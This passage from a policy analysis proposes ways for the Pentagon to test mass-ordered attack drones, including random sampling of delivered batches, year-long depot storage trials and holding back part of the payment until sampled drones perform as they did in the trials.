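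Some further trials are planned. S2MARTS describes a longer-running test environment for the third phase, possibly with GPS jamming, where companies could improve their drones in weeks. Defense Daily's *DIU Adds $500 Million Extended Range Strike Challenge To Drone Dominance* reports a separate contest for long-range drones, with a demonstration in March 2027 and user checks in June. These events would fill more of the gaps if the organisers repeated missions in cold weather and published the results with and without jamming.

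Repeat trials with specially prepared drones would still miss manufacturing faults. Orders from Gauntlet II arrive in two equal batches, so the Pentagon could pick 20 drones at random from each and have troops fly them through the original missions. If a tenth of a batch were faulty, a sample of 20 would include at least one faulty drone 88% of the time. The Pentagon could also store another 20 from each batch in an ordinary depot for a year before having troops fly them. For an order of 8,000, the two tests would use 80 drones, or 1%, at a cost of $360,000 for long-range models. Testers could keep a few more to repeat the missions that involve jamming whenever a vendor changed the guidance software.

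The present penalties encourage punctual delivery, so vendors have little financial reason to care how a drone flies after the Pentagon accepts it. As in the detection software contract described earlier, the Pentagon could hold back part of the price. It would pay the rest once the sampled drones had performed about as well as those in the trial. Because the programme fixes its prices in advance, vendors could not charge extra for the risk of losing that money, and some might not enter. Tying payment to combat results would be harder to do fairly, since a unit often cannot tell whether a drone missed because of a bad motor, a new jammer or a tired pilot. Reports from units would be more useful for choosing what to test next than for setting payment.
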